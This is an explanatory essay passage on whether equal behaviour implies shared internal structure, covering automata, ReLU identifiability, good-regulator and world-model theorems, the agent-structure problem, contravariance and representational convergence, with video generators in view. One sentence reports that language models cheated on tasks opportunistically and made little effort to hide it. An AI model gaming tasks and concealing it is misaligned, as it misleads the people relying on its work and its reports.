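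## When equal behaviour provably fixes internal structure

Outside researchers can't train probes on the leading commercial generators, so a theorem that let them infer internal structure from behaviour would be especially useful for those systems. No such theorem can cover every program. *Behavior versus structure*, an explainer on research into AI agents, points out that every computable function has infinitely many algorithms. Adding a step that does nothing makes a new one. Theorems that reach conclusions about structure therefore cover only some kinds of system, which may not include video generators.

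### The smallest machine for a task

A finite automaton is a simple computer with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between states according to fixed rules, and outputs yes or no depending on the state it ends in.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. One automaton does this with two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. Another has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and counts the 1s modulo 4. It answers yes in states 0 and 2. Given the string 10111, the first automaton finishes in "even" and the second in state 0, so both answer yes. They give the same answer on every other string as well, although only the second keeps track of the count modulo 4.

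In the four-state machine, states 0 and 2 are indistinguishable because any further symbols lead to the same answer whichever of the two the machine starts from. The same is true of states 1 and 3. Merging each pair produces the two-state machine.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from 1957, generalises this example. Two strings are equivalent if their correct answers always match after the same symbols are added to the end of both. For example, 1 and 111 are equivalent, but 1 and 11 are not. A correct automaton must be in different states after two strings that are not equivalent, or it would give the same answer when the answers should differ. It therefore needs at least one state for each class of equivalent strings. If it has exactly one for each class, the task determines which state every symbol leads to. This makes the smallest automaton for a task unique, apart from the names of its states.

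Premise 2 needs this kind of proof. Every automaton that does the task has to distinguish odd from even, so a functional conclusion follows from behaviour alone. Even in the four-state machine, someone who knew what the states meant could identify the distinction. The structural conclusion also requires the machine to be as small as possible, because nobody could tell from the four-state machine's answers that it is counting to four.

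Minimality isn't always enough to fix the structure either. A nondeterministic automaton can have several moves from the same state, and it accepts a string if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. Suppose the strings contain only 1s, and the task is to accept all of them except the empty string. One two-state machine moves to its accepting state on the first 1 and stays there. Another can stay in its starting state for any number of 1s and then move to its accepting state on the last one. No one-state machine can do the task, so both are minimal, but their transitions differ.

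A finite set of tests can prove what an automaton does only if we know a limit on its size. If two deterministic automata with m and n states ever disagree, they disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. To prove that an unknown automaton with at most four states does the even-number task, we only need to test the 31 strings of up to four symbols, including the empty one.

### Different weights, same function

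A ReLU unit, a common part of neural networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so 2·relu(3x) and relu(6x) are the same function. At x = 1 both give 6, and at x = −1 both give 0. But at x = 1 the unit's activity is 3 in the first network and 6 in the second. Multiplying any ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the output unchanged, as long as each unit keeps its connections. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders.

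Nobody would call these different mechanisms. The structural conclusion depends on whether two networks can compute the same function and still differ in some more important way.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two minimal networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units compute the same function, their weights are the same apart from reordering and sign flips. Flipping the signs of all a unit's weights makes no difference because tanh, an S-shaped function, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). As with automata, the result requires minimality, which here means that no network of the same kind with fewer hidden units computes the same function.

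Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert later proved a weaker result for deep ReLU networks. For any architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before it, they constructed a network whose function can be computed within that architecture only by copies of the network with its neurons reordered and rescaled. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that such networks also exist when every layer is at least as wide as the input. Neither result shows that a particular trained network has this property.

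Many networks have weights that can change in other ways without affecting the output. Suppose a unit in the second layer computes relu(−relu(x) − 1). Its input is never above −1, so it always outputs zero, and its outgoing weight could be 5 or 5,000. The unit would still output zero if its weight and bias changed slightly, so this isn't a rare coincidence. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that networks with extra freedoms form a set of positive measure, so randomly chosen weights have a real chance of producing one. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* describes four ways in which these freedoms arise. Its results suggest that they are more likely in deeper networks and become less likely as the input and the layers widen together.

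When reordering and rescaling units are the only ways to change a ReLU network's weights without changing its function, it is sometimes possible to work out almost everything about the network from its inputs and outputs. Each ReLU unit puts a bend in the function where the unit's input crosses zero. For example, relu(6x) bends at x = 0, where the slope changes from 0 to 6. The bends therefore reveal the units, but not whether the 6 came from 2 × 3 or 1 × 6. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* shows that a network can often be recovered up to reordering and rescaling, in practice as well as in theory. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) and *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) examine when the function determines the weights up to these changes.

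These results concern relatively simple designs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) extends the analysis to convolutional layers and to residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input. A transformer's weights can change in other ways without changing its behaviour. A standard attention head scores each pair of patches by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, so doubling every query and halving every key leaves the scores unchanged.

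The theorems also assume that two networks agree on every possible input, but real tests cover only the kinds of input that researchers have. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that weights can change without affecting the output if the change concerns only patterns that never occur in the data. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value x, weights of 1 and 3 give the same total, 4x, as weights of 2 and 2. Only a picture in which the two pixels differed would reveal the difference.

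These theorems cover only networks of the same design, so even if a denoiser and a brain behaved identically, the theorems would not imply that they share internal structure. Networks of different designs can compute the same function. For instance, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x for every x, so an engineer can add a layer to a network without changing its output.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

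Another group of theorems is meant to show that a successful system must contain a model of the world. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) began this work by studying systems that control something, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A straightforward explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

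In Conant and Ashby's setup, the state of a system and a regulator's response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has zero.

Suppose that, in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If it always produced whichever outcome was more common overall, the outcomes would be less evenly distributed and their entropy would fall. So an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. If it mixes responses that lead to the same outcome, it could use just one of them and do equally well. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response for each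 state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

That is a very weak sense of "model". A heater that never switches off has exactly one response for each state of the room, because its response is always the same. It might be an optimal regulator in an Antarctic hut, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from its response.

Conant and Ashby also conceded that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, though they called these "unnecessarily complex". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system, so the regulator has nothing to infer. He changed the proof so that the regulator has to infer the state from evidence. Even then, the proof shows only that the regulator behaves as if it first inferred the state and then chose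 a response. It might arrive at the response in some other way.

Wentworth then proposed conditions under which a regulator really would have to store a model. The regulator receives some evidence and selects what to store. Later it receives a second piece of information that determines its task. It must perform every possible task optimally while storing as little as possible.

Suppose a box contains a red, green or blue ball. One clue rules out blue and leaves red and green equally likely, and another rules out green and leaves red and blue equally likely. If all the bets are about red, the regulator can store the same thing after either clue, because the chance of red is one half in both cases. If someone might offer a bet on green, it has to store different things after the two clues. Once the possible bets are varied enough to tell any two sets of probabilities apart, the smallest adequate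 memory contains exactly the probabilities of the three colours given the clue. The theorem doesn't specify how the regulator encodes them. It also applies only to the smallest adequate memory, since a regulator with plenty of memory could just store the clue.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as new input arrives. These beliefs are sets of states the environment might be in, without probabilities. The theorem assumes very little about the regulator, but the beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation and can be trivial. For example, an observer might interpret the heater in the hut as having a single belief that never changes. The theorem therefore can't show that a system has any particular internal component.

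### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result using a more demanding test of ability. If an agent is good enough at achieving goals in an environment, its choices are sufficient to recover a predictive model of that environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal may have several steps, and its depth, n, is the number of steps. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues showed how to use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate, P̂, that satisfies

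|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. An agent that succeeds only half as often as it could needs a depth of 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, a perfect agent with a depth of 51 could give an estimate that is off by 0.02, twice the true probability.

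To get these estimates, an observer gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 20 times, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. The robot succeeds if it first turns left and the door then opens at most r times, or if it first turns right and the door then opens more than r times. When r is 5, the chance of at most five openings is 42 per cent, so a perfect robot turns right. When r is 6, the chance of at most six is 61 per cent, so it turns left. The observer sees the robot switch at 6 and estimates the probability as 6/20, or 0.3, without looking inside the robot or watching it push the door.

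Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found that simpler choices are enough. The observer could ask the same robot to choose between the door opening on one push and the door staying shut for several pushes in a row. The chance of opening is 0.3, while the chance of staying shut is about 0.34 for three pushes and 0.24 for four. A perfect robot would therefore choose three failures over one success, and one success over four failures. These two choices show that the chance of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

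Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The result does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. A robot that cares only about whether the door opens on the next push or pull needs to know only which works better. It would push if pushing worked 30 per cent of the time and pulling 20 per cent, and also if the figures were 90 and 10. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent with only immediate goals, even a perfect one, put no limits on any of the probabilities.

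### Is the recovered model inside the agent?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for anything, such as planning. The policy is the complete list of what the agent would do for each goal and history. For the robot and the sticky door, the relevant part of this list could be a table with "right" for each r from 0 to 5 and "left" for each r from 6 to 20. The number 0.3 doesn't appear in the table. The observer works it out from where the entries change.

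This gives the result an advantage over a successful probe, because information recovered from the agent's choices must affect those choices. But a table can contain this information without performing the subtask of predicting what the door will do. So although the information must be somewhere in the agent, a model recovered from its behaviour is not necessarily a functional component.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully observe their environment. The agent now has to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because otherwise it could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Since there is no time limit, an optimal agent can make its first choice and then move at random until it has happened to take the required action often enough. It only needs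 to calculate which goal is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and notes that the result might fail if the agent had limited time. It might also fail if the goals were about what the agent could observe.

### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

A similar problem concerns planning. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a page of posts on the subject, defines it as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agents. That structure usually includes a procedure for searching through options.

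The mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the answer was a useful yes. A giant lookup table like Block's is the obvious counterexample, but Garrabrant replied that perhaps only something with an agent's architecture could have produced the table. He therefore suggested the broader claim that the architecture must be in the program, its causal history, or the process that brought the program to someone's attention.

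The broader claim is more plausible but much less useful for finding out what is inside a system. If a machine plays a film crew's clip for every prompt, the clips show depth and occlusion because real dogs walked behind real vans during filming, but neither plays a part in how the machine works. A trained generator's output also traces back to real scenes, because it learned from camera footage.

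In 2022, Wentworth proposed a version that concerns only a system's internal structure. The conjecture is that a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal model of the world and a search process, and that this probability approaches 1 as such systems become more powerful. The model and the search process must be reasonably separate from everything else, with limited channels between them. Wentworth does not count proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, so the good regulator theorem does not qualify.

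It is hard to see how to prove that the parts must be separate. An agent could sample a few guesses about the world, use them to improve its plan slightly, discard them and repeat. With enough time, it should reach much the same plan as an agent that builds a full model first, without ever storing a model. It would probably need more computation, so a proof might have to assume that computation is limited.

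Alex Altair set out a more formal version in 2024, in which every program in some class is run in many different environments, and those that perform poorly or have long descriptions are discarded. The limit on length removes lookup tables, since a table covering 30 steps needs more than a billion rows even if the system observes only one bit per step. Altair asks whether the remaining programs must become more like agents as the required performance and the running time increase. The environments have to be varied because otherwise a simple trick might be enough. For example, a program that always follows the left-hand wall can get through any maze without loops. The idea is not yet precise enough to prove, because nobody has defined how to measure the degree of agent structure.

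*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, posted in March 2026, argues that language models are very capable but have little agent structure. On this view, a model contains an enormous number of small circuits that share the same weights. Each pass through the network selects circuits that suit the current problem, and the model combines them by writing one word after another. Unlike an entry in Block's table, a circuit can handle many inputs. The post's main evidence is that models of the time often tried one strategy after another, instead of using the details of a failure to design a better one. When they cheated on tasks, they did so opportunistically and made little effort to hide it afterwards.

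This argument also infers structure from behaviour, so it has the same weakness as the inference it is used against. A system with a proper search process could behave opportunistically if its search was shallow. Commenters also objected that a language model carries forward much more than the last word it wrote, because attention gives later passes access to internal activity from earlier ones. The post concedes that long written reasoning allows far more steps of computation, but leaves open how much this affects the argument.

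Even if a video generator is also a collection of shallow circuits, much like the patchwork of local rules, its computation as a whole isn't shallow. The smaller Wan 2.1 runs 50 denoising steps through 30 blocks, which makes at least 1,500 blocks in sequence. Each step passes the whole half-formed clip to the next, which is far more information than a word.

### What applies to a video generator

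The theorem about agents doesn't cover text-to-video systems, but a similar result holds for an ideal denoiser. In the earlier example, the "video" is a single number, either +1 or −1. If the two values are not equally common, a reading of exactly 0 still fits both equally well, so the best estimate depends only on how common each one is. If the probability of +1 is q, the best estimate is 2q − 1. So if an ideal denoiser outputs 0.4 for this reading, q must be 0.7.

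The same reasoning works for real videos. By Tweedie's formula, the best estimate of the clean video is xₜ + s²∇log p(xₜ), where xₜ is the noisy video, s is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability density of noisy videos. Someone with unlimited time could use an ideal denoiser's estimates to calculate how probable every clean video is.

That would be a world model in one current sense of the term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers generative video models and learned simulators, among other things. But recovering these probabilities wouldn't show that the denoiser has components for depth or objects, because an ideal denoiser for a finite training set could produce exactly the right estimates by blending stored clips.

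The theorems about structure require conditions that trained video generators don't meet. Nobody has shown that any of these generators is the smallest network that could do its job. Li and colleagues switched off a group of attention heads in Wan 2.1 and the ball still followed the same path, which suggests that the network has more parts than it needs. A generator and a human visual system also have different inputs and outputs, so the theorems couldn't show that they share an internal structure even if both were minimal.

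The reasoning behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem is more helpful for the functional conclusion, because the part that applies here doesn't require minimality. Suppose a generator makes a video in time order, and the only footage it can use to make the next stretch is the last five seconds. A dog with an unusual pattern of spots goes behind a van for ten seconds. If the dog comes out with the right spots, and this keeps happening with new patterns that the prompt doesn't describe, then something the generator carries forward must differ from one dog to another, because otherwise it could only guess the pattern. The difference could be in a separate memory, or even in faint variations in the pixels of the van.

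This argument fails for a denoiser that has the whole clip in its grid, because it doesn't have to carry anything forward. The argument is stronger if a user can steer the video while it runs, for example by asking for a close-up of the dog or a view of its other side. The generator is then much like Wentworth's regulator, which has to store evidence before it receives the task. The generator would have to carry forward every visible detail that a later request might require.

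## Whether hard tasks leave only a few workable mechanisms

The theorems about structure don't cover trained video generators, so premise 4, that functions this demanding have few feasible mechanisms, still needs support. Neuroscientists have a more general argument for a similar premise. Many of them use artificial networks as models of the brain, so they need to know when a network that can do a task is likely to do it the way an animal does.

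The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins named this argument the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). The harder a task is, and the tighter the limits on what a system can use, the fewer systems can do it, so any two that succeed are likely to be alike. A network that only has to tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background could compare their areas, count their corners or check a few well-chosen pixels. None of these tricks would let it sort photographs into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins draw a parallel with evolution, in which several lineages separately developed fins that are alike in the ways that matter for swimming.

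Applied to a video generator, the argument has three premises:

- The task is so hard that few systems can do it.
- The generator and human vision do the same task under similar limits.
- If few systems can do a task, those that can will resemble each other.

### Measuring how hard a task is

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. For example, a system that can sort photographs into a thousand categories can also tell the dogs from the cats. So the systems that can do the harder task are a subset of those that can do the easier one, which is why Cao and Yamins call their principle a tautology.

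This definition can rank two tasks only if one includes the other. People with good eyesight can't produce a video from a written description, and a video generator can't catch a ball, so neither task is harder by this definition. The definition also doesn't measure how many solutions are left. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories could have far fewer solutions than telling two shapes apart and still have billions.

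*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) replaces the ranking with a number for each layer of a network, the minimum number of units the layer must use for the network to perform the task. Tasks with higher minimums count as harder. A ReLU unit counts as used if its input is positive in some cases and negative in others, and if its output affects the next layer.

Two networks have less room to differ in the units they use. Suppose both networks receive two numbers, x and y. One has a ReLU unit for x and another for y, and the other has units for x + y and x − y. Before the ReLUs, a linear recoding (adding and subtracting multiples of the numbers) turns either network's activity into the other's. No linear recoding does this after the ReLUs, because the outputs of one network bend where x or y is zero, the outputs of the other bend along the diagonals, and a linear recoding can't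 move a bend. So if a linear recoding turns one network's activity into the other's at two successive layers, their used units at the earlier layer must match one to one. If that layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 of them, at least 80 have a counterpart in the other network.

A further theorem shows that if the last layers of two networks match up to a linear recoding, and no layer has redundant units, then the earlier layers must match too. There are exceptions, but randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. Training does not choose weights at random, but Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would favour the exceptions. They leave this open, along with whether real networks and brains have few enough redundant units for the theorem to apply. They point out that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each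 layer.

These theorems are the best support so far for the contravariance principle, but they apply only to networks that already agree at the last layer. A denoiser's last layer outputs an estimate of a clean clip, which no part of the human visual system has to produce. The theorems are more promising for comparing two generators trained on the same clips with the same autoencoder.

### Different limits and different histories

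The argument depends on both systems facing similar resource limits, because without limits even a lookup table would work. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to see a ball in time to catch it, while a video generator can use a rack of chips and spend minutes on a five-second clip. Cao and Yamins accept that brains and artificial networks differ in materials, speed, energy supply and development, and they expect similar solutions only to the extent that the tasks and resources are similar. They suggest that the best networks to compare with brains are just large enough to do the task.

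They also warn that a feature can be common in nature without being necessary. An ancestor may have happened on one of several workable solutions and passed it on. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately, and both have a lens because there are few ways to focus a sharp image. But in a vertebrate's eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their nerve fibres run behind those cells. Someone who knew only how hard it is to form an image could have predicted the lens but not the blind spot.

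Anyone who draws the structural conclusion therefore needs to specify which features of human vision they expect a generator to share. Features that follow from geometry, such as near things shifting more than far ones when a camera moves, are good candidates, unlike those that depend on how neurons grow or on the traits an early fish happened to have.

### Few solutions can still be very different

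A demanding task can leave only a handful of mechanisms that have little in common. Similarly, the equation x² = 1,000,000 has only two solutions, 1,000 and −1,000, and they are far apart, whereas infinitely many numbers lie between 0 and 1 and no two of them differ by more than 1.

Cao and Yamins claim only that successful systems will be similar in "functionally relevant ways". If this means the systems share whatever the task requires, the claim is true but supports only the functional conclusion. The structural conclusion follows only if the systems share more, such as the steps they use to estimate depth, even if other steps would have worked.

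Interpretability researchers make a similar distinction about universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal features or circuits. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues distinguished a strong version, in which every such network develops the same features and circuits, from a weak version, in which each network may develop a different selection from the same limited family. They found support for the weak version in small networks trained on operations from abstract algebra. These networks all seemed to use one general method but differed in the components they built it from.

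Weak universality would not be enough to support the structural conclusion. If five mechanisms were workable and each system were equally likely to end up with any of them, two systems would share a mechanism only one time in five.

### How similar separately trained networks are

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from comparing networks with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text are like those shadows in that both give a partial view of the same world.

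A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. Two pictures, or two captions, are near each other if their lists are similar. Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption according to the language model. The picture's score is the fraction of those ten captions that belong to those ten pictures, so two matches give a score of 0.2. Random choices would score about 0.01 on average.

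In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled each other more closely, while weak models varied more. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, although they had learned from text alone. But the match between vision and language models reached only 0.16, meaning that they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

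They also proved convergence for an idealised case. A network learns which observations tend to occur close together, and the similarity it assigns to observations a and b comes to

log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) )

plus a constant. If dogs and leads occur together four times as often as chance would predict, this is log 4, or about 1.4. When every picture and every sentence corresponds to exactly one event, the frequencies are the same in pictures as in text, so both networks arrive at the same similarities. Real captions are much looser, because "a dog on a beach" fits countless pictures. Huh and colleagues accept that this may cap how closely the two can agree.

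Huh and colleagues start from the contravariance principle to explain convergence, but they expect larger networks to converge more, whereas Cao and Yamins rely on tight limits. Extra capacity adds possible solutions, so it helps convergence only if training keeps picking the same one. Huh and colleagues suggest that it does, because training favours simple solutions and may favour them more strongly in larger networks.

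Networks might reach the same solution because they learn in the same way, not because the task allows no other. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) supports this. The experiments trained small networks one after another on neuroscience tasks and penalised each network for activity that resembled its predecessors'. The later networks still solved the tasks, but with different internal dynamics, and some did better under difficult conditions outside their training. The usual solutions were common because ordinary training favours them. Nobody knows whether evolution and childhood learning favour the same kinds of solution.

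### Larger tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Two models may pick the same neighbours from a set of 1,024 pictures because the set contains nothing better. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding more pictures. Given a picture of a car and plenty of alternatives, a vision model might choose another car in the same pose, while a language model might choose a caption about the same car model, and both choices would be reasonable. For one vision model and one language model, the agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million.

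Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so having more pictures doesn't fully explain the fall. Some agreement between vision and language also remained. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, the score stayed stable. The models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. A smaller test with video and text showed the same pattern.

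Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to check whether two models ranked the distances between pictures in the same order. Vision and language models agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as much as vision models agreed with each other, and lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words did not improve that agreement further.

Researchers disagree about whether better language models are still becoming more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that agreement between vision and language models remains well below agreement between models of the same kind.

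Whether larger models appear more alike also depends on how similarity is measured. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a test by Gröger and colleagues (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) that corrected for the higher similarity scores larger models can get by chance. After the correction, the rise in similarity with model size largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data. It remained for measures that count shared neighbours, though the distances to those neighbours did not become more alike. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that counting neighbours does not constrain distances. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 100.

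Other results are more favourable to convergence. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgements. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data show the same world and the training examples pair the same states of it. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained with this result in mind, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size. Convergence therefore seems to depend much more on how a network learns than on how capable it is.

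A video generator and human vision both deal with moving pictures, so their representations might be more similar than those of a vision model and a language model. Even then, a high similarity score would be only a first step towards showing that they share internal structure, because different mechanisms can produce similar representations.

### Shared needs instead of a shared ideal

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) explains convergence differently. "Umwelt" is biologists' term for the part of the world an animal can sense and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. The paper proposes that two systems develop similar representations to the extent that they share inputs, goals and limits. On this view, a network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to find tumours will pick up different features, and neither will have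 a worse model of the world.

If, as one hypothesis holds, all capable systems are approaching one ideal representation, the remaining differences should look like errors and shrink as systems improve. Bosch and colleagues argue instead that many differences are systematic and useful. For example, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three. People who learn to read develop a brain region for written words. Many image networks recognise objects largely by texture, while people rely more on shape.

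The examples from other species are weaker evidence than they seem, because Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems optimised for many different tasks, and a mantis shrimp may not qualify. The examples from image networks are also inconclusive, since those networks might rely less on texture as they improve. Bosch and colleagues expect systematic differences to remain however much capacity and data a system has, but acknowledge that this is debatable. Their account fits the results for existing systems better. They predict that some systems will share some representations, which is roughly what Koepke and colleagues found.

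It also leads to more specific expectations about video generators. People film what interests them, usually from about eye level, so a generator's training data overlap with what human vision has to handle. But its task is quite different, because it doesn't have to act on the scene, and a denoiser that processes the whole clip at once doesn't have to keep hidden objects in memory. One would therefore expect generators to resemble human vision more closely in how they represent the layout of surfaces than in how they track hidden objects.

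### One rhythm from many circuits

In biology, circuits that differ internally can perform the same function. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach, in which three kinds of cell fire one after another in a repeating rhythm. They built about 20 million versions of the circuit by varying the cells and the strengths of the seven connections between them. About 450,000 versions, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range recorded in real lobsters. A connection that was strong in one of these circuits could be weak or absent in another.

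Only 2 per cent of the circuits produced the rhythm, and those still differed widely. This is a direct counterexample to the premise that the solutions to a task must be similar if most candidates fail it, at least if similar means having similar connection strengths. The circuits are more alike at a coarser level, since they all consist of the same three kinds of cell, which are active in turn.

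A defender of the contravariance principle could also reply that keeping one rhythm under one set of conditions is an easy task. Real circuits have to keep working as the sea warms and cools. When Marder's group warmed the same circuit in crabs, the rhythm persisted across the normal temperature range but broke down above it, in different ways in different animals. The circuits therefore differed in ways nobody could have seen from their behaviour in normal conditions.

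Artificial networks with the same design can solve a task in different ways. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes networks with identical settings that gave the same outputs in training but learned qualitatively different solutions. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks that learned to switch between rhythms also developed several internal structures across separate training runs. However, the relative independence of the group of units behind the slowest rhythm was largely consistent across runs.

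Harder tasks may reduce this variety, but only at some levels of description. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study by Ann Huang, Satpreet Singh and colleagues in which harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike but their weights less alike. Yamins and Nayebi expected this, because many sets of weights can carry out the same computation. The finding supports the contravariance principle if "mechanism" means how activity unfolds over time, but counts against it if "mechanism" means connection strengths.

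### Drawing a skull and predicting an orbit

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site bred new ones from them over many generations. The other had the same architecture but learned to copy the finished picture through ordinary training.

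A bred network and a trained network produced practically identical pictures of a skull. In the bred network, units corresponded to recognisable parts of the skull, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the same information was broken up and tangled, so changing a weight distorted several things at once. Koepke and colleagues cite work by Kumar and others as a sign that matching behaviour does not imply shared structure.

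Drawing a single picture is about as easy as a drawing task can be, so the contravariance principle allows many solutions. A video generator has to cover an enormous range of scenes, which may well force better internal organisation. But the pairs show that how a network reaches a solution can matter even when the architecture and output are the same, and a video generator and a human visual system reach their solutions in very different ways.

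Predicting the motion of planets is harder. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, also in 2025, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very well. They then trained it a little further to output the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that fitted its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they recovered looked nothing like this and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

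The transformer may have had information about forces that the extra training failed to bring out. But there was never much reason to think that predicting orbits requires Newton's law, since Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. Similarly, a video generator could produce a convincing bouncing ball by fitting a familiar type of curve, without estimating gravity.

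### Differences that disappear under another comparison

Some apparent differences between mechanisms depend on where in the model researchers look. One disputed case is clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because the numbers start again after 12. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that small transformers had learned two different procedures for it, which they called the Clock and the Pizza.

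The Clock and the Pizza both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock adds the angles, as if turning the hour hand by nine hours and then by five more. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 2 is in the direction of 1, and the midpoint of 9 and 5 is in the direction of 7. Both pairs add up to 2 on a clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the line from 1 to 7, so a network can work out the answer from which line the midpoint is on. But 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The Pizza is therefore less reliable when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. The real networks, which had 59 numbers instead of 12, combined several circles with the numbers in different orders.

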